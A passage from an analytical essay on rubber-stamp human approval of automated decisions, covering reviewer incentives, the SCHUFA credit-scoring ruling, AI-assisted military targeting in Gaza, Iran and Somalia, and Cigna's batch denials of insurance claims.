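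The comparison also depends on the machine's error rate staying the same. Suppose parliament changes the benefit rules and the program keeps applying the old ones, so that it is wrong in 30% of cases. At 1,000 cases a day, an office without real review now makes 300 wrong decisions a day instead of 10. Nine such days in a working year of 250 would be enough for it to make more wrong decisions that year than the old office, where the machine erred 10% of the time and a reviewer caught most of the errors. This assumes the old machine had no such days, but if it had, a reviewer who still read the files would probably have noticed the problem on the first morning.

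An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in one group. Imagine that 20 of the 1,000 claimants have recently changed their names, and that the program fails to match half of them to their records. If it makes no other mistakes, its error rate is 1% overall but 50% for these 20 people. If a claimant applies again, the same program will probably make the same mistake. Tired caseworkers also make mistakes, but another caseworker might not repeat them.

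### What the employer saves, and what it buys

Real review is expensive. The office would need 100 reviewers to spend 288 seconds on each of its 10,000 daily cases. If each reviewer costs €50,000 a year, 100 would cost €5 million. Keeping only ten costs €500,000, which saves the office €4.5 million a year.

Pretence is profitable when this saving exceeds the expected penalty, which is the penalty for breaking the rule multiplied by the chance of detection. If the penalty is €100 million and the chance of detection in a given year is 1%, the expected penalty is only €1 million, and the office still gains €3.5 million. The chance would have to exceed 4.5% to make pretence unprofitable. If the chance were 0.1%, the penalty would have to exceed €4.5 billion. As the chance approaches zero, almost any saving is enough, and the chance is often low because an empty approval leaves much the same records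 as a careful one.

Employers have their own reasons to want accurate decisions, but some errors hurt them more than others. A bank loses money when it lends to someone who cannot repay, so it has good reason to check the machine's approvals. When it turns down someone who would have repaid, it loses only the profit on one loan and will probably never find out, while the applicant bears most of the harm. The bank's self-interest therefore gives the least protection to the people whom rules on automated refusals are supposed to protect.

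If the office trusts the machine, it could also save the last €500,000 by employing no reviewers. It keeps ten, which suggests that their signatures are useful to it even when they sign without exercising judgment.

Part of a reviewer's value to an employer is legal. Crootof and colleagues list several ways existing law encourages organisations to keep a person in an automated process. These include regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging the process so that lighter rules apply, as well as liability rules and the protection that a human decision-maker can give a decision against challenge in court. Crootof and colleagues also list arbitrage and liability as reasons to remove people. Wilson and colleagues give an example of an incentive to keep a person from the AI Liability Directive, a proposal the EU has since withdrawn. The draft excluded systems in which a human played a role, so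 a company had a reason to say its system had a human in the loop without explaining what that human did.

A reviewer also gives the employer someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this. Engineers design the front of a car to crumple in a crash, absorbing the force to protect the passengers. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if that operator had little control over it, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

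Companies and armies can assign responsibility this way without any bad intent. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, the software company Palantir has repeatedly said that its products do not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible for what happens in their area, whatever automated tool they use. Someone should answer for a strike, but the arrangement becomes a crumple zone when that person had neither the time nor the information to prevent the mistake.

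Blame could make reviewers more careful by giving them more to gain from catching errors. But they face blame only for errors that someone later discovers, and a reviewer with 29 seconds for a review may be unable to avoid those however hard she tries. Any part of the penalty that falls on her also no longer deters the employer, which set her workload.

A human signature reassures the public too. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a person, as if the strengths of the two would simply add up. Ben Green, whose 2022 article Wilson and colleagues quote, argues that human-oversight policies "legitimize" flawed algorithms in government. If he is right, an approver who catches nothing is worse than useless, because her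 presence helps an agency bring in a machine that the public might otherwise have rejected.

### SCHUFA and the legal exemption

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this problem in *Case C‑634/21* in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind her score and erase what she said was wrong.

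SCHUFA told her the score, which Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) gives as 85.96%, and described its method in broad terms. It would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

If the Court had accepted that argument, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the lender, which had made the decision, generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The judges saw a gap in legal protection and a risk of "circumventing Article 22".

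The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that where the score plays such a "determining role", producing it is already an automated decision under Article 22. The GDPR forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, including the right to have a human step in and the right to contest the result.

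The judges relied on how closely the bank's refusals followed the scores, a kind of agreement rate, and did not ask whether anyone at the bank had read the file. A careful loan officer with good reasons to agree with nearly every low score would produce the same pattern, so the ruling can also cover lenders whose staff do use their own judgment. This does not hurt the applicant, who gets her explanation either way.

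The right to human intervention may also work better than routine approval because people are more likely to contest a decision when it is wrong. Errors are therefore more common among contested cases than among all cases. The error rate may be high enough to meet the reviewer's effort condition, making it worthwhile for her to check contested cases even when the machine is right 99% of the time overall. Their objections also give her something to look for. The right doesn't help people who never learn that they can object.

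The judgment left a loophole. Verfassungsblog points out that, on the Court's reasoning, the same score may be a decision when one bank treats it as the only criterion but not when another weighs it among several. SCHUFA could not know its own duties without knowing in advance how each customer will use a score. *To Score Is to Decide* suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and notes that American law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors behind them, however the scores are later used.

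MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* interprets the judgment as covering any case where an automated score is decisive, even if it is not the only factor. Bristows' *who is making the automated decisions*, a law firm's commentary, says a score may fall outside the rule if the lender relies heavily on other factors, and that nobody has yet defined how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. A lender that wants to avoid the rule could therefore have its staff record factors that did not affect the decision, and a regulator would have to compare scores with outcomes to notice.

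The judges also tied their argument about circumvention to cases with three parties: the agency, the lender and the applicant. A welfare office that runs its own program and employs its own caseworkers cannot shift responsibility to a separate company, and the judgment does not settle how much its caseworkers must do. The reasoning about a determining role could extend to them, but another court would have to decide that.

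### Dropping the rule openly

A government that finds human approval too slow can change the rule that requires it instead of faking the approval. The United States and Britain have both been considering this for weapons.

The passage in the Pentagon's April 2026 doctrine about AI starting actions while people monitor is in a new chapter on the future of targeting, so it does not permit anything today. The chapter also goes beyond monitoring, saying that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere, the document warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them.

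Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. At the end of May 2026, Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the *Financial Times* that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because adversaries would not accept the same limits. A Greek account of the interview, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), adds that he had exceptional cases in mind and saw no conflict with official policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that other NATO countries are having the same debate, and that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators.

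Carns's claim that his view fits the existing policy is easier to defend than it sounds, because the policy does not state how much human involvement is appropriate. A government could argue that an officer who sets a weapon's area and type of target in advance has been involved enough. A ministry may therefore not need to break or repeal the policy to limit officers to that role.

Other British statements sound firmer but use the same phrase. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the defence ministry chose 26 companies in January 2026 to develop decision-support software for targeting, while saying it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". In a parliamentary answer reported in UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, another minister, Luke Pollard, promised to keep context-appropriate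 human involvement and retain human responsibility for the use of force. Britain has since changed government, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government has "doubled down" on its AI ambitions.

Governments that can relax the rule openly may have little reason to pretend to follow it. An army that expects permission next year takes a needless risk by cheating now. If so, fake approval should be most common where the rule is hardest to change, as with a privacy law that covers a whole continent, and less common in armed forces that write their own doctrine. Nothing in the Pentagon's chapter or in Carns's remarks shows that either military is breaking its present rules.

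But a government that announces that machines will choose targets loses the public reassurance the rule provides, and it can no longer blame an operator when a strike goes wrong. It also gives its rivals a reason to do the same. If it keeps the rule on paper and approves without checking, it may gain the speed while others who still believe in the rule stay slow. The temptation to do this grows if each side suspects the other of doing it already. Carns's argument about adversaries is an argument for dropping the rule, but a less candid official could use it to justify quietly ignoring the rule.

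Openness is also a matter of degree. The Pentagon's April doctrine is not classified, but the latest edition the public can read is from 2018. The change became known because Bloomberg had seen the document. Anyone relying on public documents would still have believed that the older doctrine applied.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. He thinks they should redesign it rather than abandon it, by agreeing now which judgments must stay human. British targeting practice already separates two of these judgments. A legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a local population against it, and no fixed rule determines whether a strike is wise.

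If ten reviewers have 10,000 cases and the rule requires approval for only the 1,000 most serious, they can spend 288 seconds on each of those instead of 29. The other 9,000 would go through with no human check, and the government would have to admit and defend that. It would also need a sound way to pick the 1,000, because if the same machine sorts the cases, it may mark some of the cases it got most wrong as routine.

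### Losing review without deciding to

Real review can also be lost without anyone intending it. In the office with 1,000 cases a day, ten reviewers and a machine that errs 10% of the time, the caseload might grow by 5% a month while the staff stays the same. The first month's growth would cut the time per case by about 14 seconds, which hardly anyone would notice. In just under four years, the time per case would fall from 288 seconds to 29.

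Meanwhile, engineers correct the machine's mistakes, most likely starting with the common and obvious ones. The remaining errors are rarer and harder to spot, so checking takes more effort and catches fewer of them. If the effort per check doubles to 2 and the catch rate halves to 0.4, the error rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile rises from 2.5% to 10%. Reviewers may then stop checking while the machine is still wrong in one case in twelve.

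The reviewers' manager sees a backlog under control and a slowly rising rate of agreement with the machine, which would also rise if the machine were getting better. Nobody has ordered the reviewers to stop reading the files, and they may have stopped gradually.

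## Approving targets in Gaza and in the 2026 Iran war

Detailed accounts from two recent wars describe how soldiers approve a machine's recommendations. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that one person spent only seconds on each target. In the American campaign against Iran in 2026, a school passed through a chain of specialists as a proposed target, and apparently none of them rechecked the old record that listed it as a military site. If these accounts are right, human approval failed in both wars, but for different reasons.

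### Lavender and the 20-second check

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is the main source on Lavender, an Israeli program that marks people as suspected militants. The magazine and its sister publication Local Call interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and used AI to find targets. All six are anonymous, and some go by a letter, such as B., a senior officer who supplied much of the detail.

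According to the officers, Lavender's developers gave it information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating characteristics include changing phones every few months, moving house often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The commander called people a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, though he also wrote that humans would still decide whether to attack.

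Someone still has to choose the score above which a person becomes a target, and the officers said this threshold changed. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people. B. said superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days when there were too few, the army attacked at a lower threshold. At times a broader definition of "Hamas operative" included police officers and civil defence workers.

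For roughly the first two weeks of the war, the army used Lavender only as an aid. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the officers said, the army approved the lists for general use. Officers no longer had to find out why the program had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

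Checking a sample is a sensible way to estimate the machine error rate, e, but the estimate holds only for the threshold in use at the time. When commanders lower the threshold, the list expands to include people who resemble militants less closely, and the error rate will normally rise. The estimate also depends on what "affiliated" means. One officer asked whether it covered someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago. Even if the error rate had been known to be exactly 10%, nobody could have used it to identify which people were listed by mistake.

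For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was there by mistake. B. usually checked by listening to the target's voice. He said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". The army also had to assess the expected harm to civilians before a strike, but this assessment covered the people around the target and did not test whether he was a militant.

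This check was slightly better than nothing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and ten of those were women. The check would reject the ten women and, on the army's assumption, no real militants, so its catch rate (h) would be 10% and its false-alarm rate (f) zero. It would still let 90 mistakes through, and 9.1% of the approved targets would be wrong instead of 10%. For a man marked by mistake, h was zero. Most of the mistakes the officers described could easily involve men: a militant's relative, someone with the same name and nickname, a civil defence worker with a similar pattern of calls, or a person using a phone that once belonged to a militant.

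Listening for longer would not have exposed any of these mistakes, because a man's voice does not show whether he is innocent. The officer needed different evidence, which would have taken time to examine. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If a proper examination took an hour, 50 officers would need about three months. The officers said that the army skipped this examination to save time and produce more targets.

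One of them defended that choice, saying that in war there is no time to establish every target's guilt, so an officer's time is worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that grieving soldiers would have made a worse list, although the article includes no comparison. His argument supports using the program's list but gives no reason to think that a person's approval improved it.

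Mistakes were also far more harmful than in a welfare office, where a claimant can appeal. According to the officers, the army preferred to bomb the marked men at home, usually at night with their families present. Two officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is a related program that recommends buildings instead of people. According to The Conversation, an earlier +972 report said it generated targets "almost automatically" and quoted a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". A human analyst decides whether to forward each recommendation. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the program produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas the military had previously produced 50 a year. He said the military attacked half of the program's targets.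 His figures do not show whether the other half were rejected after careful review or the air force had more targets than it could bomb.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejects this account. In its statement to +972 Magazine, it denied that it used AI to incriminate people or that a kill list existed. It described the programs as "auxiliary tools" for officers. It said an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate under international law and the military's own directives.

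The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) also published a longer response on its website. It had sent the text to The Guardian, which printed it as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The response begins with the attack of 7 October 2023 and accuses Hamas of operating from homes, hospitals, mosques and schools and using civilians as human shields. The IDF states that it strikes only military targets and operatives and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. It calls some of the claims baseless and says others reflect a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law.

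The IDF says it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one, a denial that The Washington Times (2024) also reported. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, quotes the IDF's description of Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The IDF says the database gives analysts current information on members of armed groups and is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and repeats that analysts must make independent examinations. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, adds that the IDF had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

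Parts of both accounts can be true. Analysts can consult a program's scores in a database, and a directive can require an independent examination of each target while the officers on duty spend 20 seconds on it. The IDF's statement mostly describes what its rules require. It gives no figures for how long analysts took or how many recommendations they rejected. But the officers said that the protocol was to check that the target was a man, and that the army had approved this, not just that people had broken the rules. That conflicts with a rule requiring a full examination of every target, unless the officers were describing only part of the operation or their commanders had set the rule aside.

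The denial that the IDF uses predictive software is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Col. Yoav", who commanded Unit 8200's centre for data science and AI, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. +972 Magazine obtained footage of the lecture, so this evidence doesn't depend on the six officers. But the colonel stressed that people made the decisions, and he was talking about the fighting of May 2021, so the lecture doesn't show how officers checked targets two and a half years later.

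Of the six officers, four gave the figure of 37,000 and one, B., described the 20-second check. The Guardian's reports add no new witnesses, because +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). After nearly nine months of war, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy. It added that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF lets outsiders examine its systems.

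Casualty figures are also almost no help in judging whether reviewers caught misidentified men. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data that put civilians at five out of six Palestinians killed by May 2025, or 83%. That share includes bystanders, so it is not the error rate of a target list. If every target had been a real militant and each strike had also killed five civilians, the share would also be 83%. At 15 civilians for each militant, the lower of the limits reported for junior targets, it would be 94%. The 83% figure may show how much harm to bystanders the army accepted.

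### How a school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reconstructs how the school became a target, largely from interviews with officials who were directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation and asked not to be named.

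The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. American intelligence continued to classify the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Military Times recounts a CNN report that the outdated information came from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency.

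Bloomberg reported in June that an analyst noticed the change as early as 2019 and logged remarks about it, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database. Planners use that database to choose targets, so they would not come across the remarks.

Early in 2026, US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, began listing targets whose destruction might paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The naval arm of the Revolutionary Guard ranked high. Staff entered the Minab school site, under its old classification, into Maven Smart System along with other candidates. Maven is Palantir's software for planning and running military operations, which combines more than 150 kinds of data. The school site was among the recommended targets for the first day.

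In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each target served the operation's aims. People involved in the investigation said that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. That figure covers preparing the lists, not the final approval of a strike, so it does not show how long anyone spent on the school. The officials also said that the order for an overwhelming first assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, had left less time to finalise targets.

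Another possible check had almost disappeared by then. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon had built up teams to reduce civilian harm. These teams map the civilians around a target, assess whether any are likely to be present and suggest less risky ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, cutting staff by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the teams out of planning. Such a review had become routine but was not mandatory, so Centcom could skip it without breaking a rule. It is uncertain whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

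### Many reviewers, one record

The steps from intelligence to strike, which soldiers call the *kill chain*, traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If each of these six groups independently caught half of the wrong targets that reached it, only one wrong target in 64 would get through.

That calculation fails when the reviewers rely on the same record. Suppose 100 wrong targets enter the chain and 33 of them look correct in the database. The six groups would catch nearly all of the other 67, but about 34 wrong targets would still be approved. A seventh reviewer using the same database would hardly change that number. One person who compared every target with recent satellite images, and caught 80% of the outdated entries, would reduce it to about seven.

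A lawyer in such a chain could have worked carefully and rightly advised that the military may strike a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, and a targeting officer could have rightly chosen a missile suited to the building. Their approval would depend on what the file contained, and they would reject a file with a visible flaw. The Minab case therefore fits the definition of nominal approval less well than the reported practice in Gaza. Reviewers who take a record on trust catch none of the mistakes in it, but they may catch many mistakes of other kinds.

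The strike alone also can't show that Centcom's reviewers were poor at catching mistakes. If ten of 1,000 proposed targets had been wrong and reviewers had caught nine, one would still have got through. The officials' description of the process is stronger evidence of a general weakness, because the same shortcuts would have affected other targets.

The officials said one of those shortcuts was relying too much on Maven. Some Centcom staff expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though nobody has explained why. If they took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound, they made the omission error that psychologists had observed in flight simulators. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts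 agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract defines them. Soldiers could therefore rely on the software to check the intelligence when Palantir believed they were checking it themselves.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already found some anomalies. The function can help only if Maven has access to the contrary evidence, and the analyst's remarks from 2019 were in a separate system. It also gives staff more reason to treat the absence of a flag as approval.

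### Whether AI was at fault

Soon after the strike, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports this view, but also a preliminary Centcom assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

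The case for blaming people is strong. People had failed to update the classification, and a planner working on paper could have copied the same outdated entry. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, he also said targeting had become a moribund career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and he could barely find people for such jobs as early as 2017.

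The officials who criticised the use of AI said that some staff relied on Maven too much when planners were already in a hurry. They did not claim that Maven had mistaken a school for a barracks. Bad data and excessive trust in software may both have contributed. It is much less certain that the older, slower process would have saved the school. A few more hours would have helped if someone had used them to look at recent images rather than reread the same database entry.

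Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. His claim establishes at most that there was a human in the loop. It does not establish whether a human had verified that the target was accurate, a question Military Times describes as central to the inquiries.

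United Nations investigators used this second standard and concluded that the United States had not met its duty to take every feasible step to confirm the target was military. They judged this failure worse than negligence and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

The Pentagon's own report could answer more of these questions. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released it when the newspaper published its account. In May, Cooper had promised Congress transparency but had not made clear how much the public would see. The officials' account does not establish who gave the final approval, what that person saw on the screen, or whether anyone opened a recent image of the site. It would also help to know how many proposed targets reviewers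 removed from the lists and why. If they had removed other sites because the records were old, the school would look like an exception, but if they had removed almost none, the whole review would be in doubt.

### The Chinese ship

In another case from the same war, a late check apparently prevented a dangerous mistake. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, describes an intelligence report that circulated through the US military that spring. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Hindustan Times' summary of the story, *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, says that the military planned for armed personnel to board the ship and that aircraft were already in the air.

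A chatbot had produced the false claim. An analyst with a special operations command had asked it about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Because the report was in the usual format, colleagues who received it would have had no obvious reason to suspect that its conclusion came from a chatbot.

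Summaries of CNN's story differ on what stopped the operation. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that officials examined the underlying information shortly before the planned boarding and found that the identification was wrong. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that the effort ended when officials learned that AI had generated the claim. The difference matters for judging the review, because officials who reject every report that a chatbot helped write will also reject accurate ones.

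CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved commented, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. If the account is accurate, it is evidence that people can still overrule a machine's conclusion after a rushed operation has begun. It also shows that this can happen late, since the analyst was the first person able to check the chatbot's answer and passed it on.

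Somebody may have looked again because boarding a Chinese ship risked a conflict between two nuclear powers, and because there was only one ship to investigate. The school in Minab, by contrast, was one of more than 1,000 targets. A military that reserves its closest checks for the operations that most worry its leaders will catch some grave errors but may miss others in files that seem routine.

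### Maven in Somalia

A handful of cases can't show how a targeting system affects harm in general. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for a broader pattern in Somalia, using records from Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm in war. The Intercept also published the study, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the programme's image-recognition software reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before its arrival with the two years after. The table takes its figures from a summary of the study by the news site Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and adds deaths per strike.

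| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by only six or seven percentage points. With so few strikes, the margin of error on that difference is about eleven points, so the rise could be due to chance.

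Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but his administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Looser standards of human approval could have raised the number of deaths even without the software.

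The study also does not separate strikes that used Maven from those that did not. That information is classified, and a military spokesperson told Airwars that there was "no way of knowing" whether a later strike in Iraq had used it. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but he does not claim that it caused the increase. The figures support his conclusion, but they do not rule out a benefit, because looser rules could have hidden one. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. A proper test would require data on what the software recommended and what the reviewers rejected for each strike.

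Shabibi also describes a strike in which the software seems to have worked correctly. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was treating the people in the vehicle as enemies, and measuring how accurately Maven detects vehicles would not have revealed it.

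A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover such systems. Bot Mutiny, citing the Intercept article, reports that states at a UN conference in November 2026 were deciding whether to open negotiations. The definition before them covers only systems that both select and strike targets, which would exclude software such as Maven that identifies targets for people to approve. A targeting system could therefore fall outside the treaty even if its human approver never refused anything, much as a company with a token reviewer might fall outside Article 22 if the article is read literally.

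### How firm the evidence is

| Case | On the record | From anonymous sources | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | The IDF used automatic tools to produce targets quickly; an officer described ranking people and setting a threshold | The list of 37,000, the 90% result and the 20-second check | The check caught none of the men marked by mistake |
| Minab | The strike, and satellite images of a separate school site | The 2019 remarks, the listing through Maven, the faster preparation and the missing civilian-harm review | Nobody compared the record with recent images before the strike |
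| Chinese ship | The military has confirmed nothing | The false report, the planned boarding and the late discovery | High stakes prompted the closer look |
| Somalia | Airwars' counts of alleged strikes and reported deaths | No essential part of the comparison | Any effect of Maven on civilian harm |

None of these cases shows that anyone decided to give up control to a machine. At Minab, the officials described rushed planners, a neglected database and deep staff cuts, all of which can be explained without anyone handing decisions to software. The approval of Lavender's lists comes closest, but even there, by the officers' account, people chose the threshold, accepted an error rate they had measured and set limits on civilian deaths, though they applied these decisions to thousands of people at once and stopped deciding about each person.

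Whether that was also defection depends on the IDF's directives, which its statements only summarise. If the directives required an independent examination of every target, and commanders knowingly replaced it with a check of the target's sex, they broke a rule that the IDF says it follows. If the directives allowed the shorter check, the officers may have complied while adding almost nothing to the machine's judgment.

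## Approving machine decisions in companies: insurance claims and software agents

Companies guard their records of who approved what, but outsiders have seen more of these records than of any army's equivalent. Journalists have obtained an insurer's internal spreadsheets, courts have ordered insurers to hand over documents, and software companies automatically log each change to their code and each review of it. Most of these records show how many decisions people approved and how quickly.

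### Cigna's batches of denials

In many American states, a doctor employed by a health insurer must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and its partner The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an article about this review at one of the country's largest insurers. It draws on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

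Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Staff listed the illnesses for which Cigna would cover each test or treatment. A program checks the procedure and diagnosis on a claim against this list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the program marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, one of the company's doctors. Former employees said that medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

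According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, and a batch of 50 takes a minute. The article doesn't explain how the time was measured.

Cigna disputes the figure, but the number of claims alone rules out long reviews. A monthly scorecard showed medical directors how many PxDx cases they had handled, and one of them had rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had spent eight hours on claims on each of the 41 weekdays in those months, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. This calculation relies on former Cigna doctors, who said that the scorecard numbers were the total number of denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

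Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of the denials. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The outside reviewer disagreed with the second doctor even though that doctor had cited the records, so consulting a patient's records does not guarantee a good decision.

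Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, said Cigna wanted it because an ordinary denial passes through a nurse and a medical director and can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Paying for cheap tests had therefore been less expensive than denying them. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, which until then it had always paid for without review. Officials estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Processing those denials by hand at $200 each would have cost about $3.6 million, so the change would save money only if the doctor's review cost less than about $135 per claim.

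### What Cigna says its doctors approve

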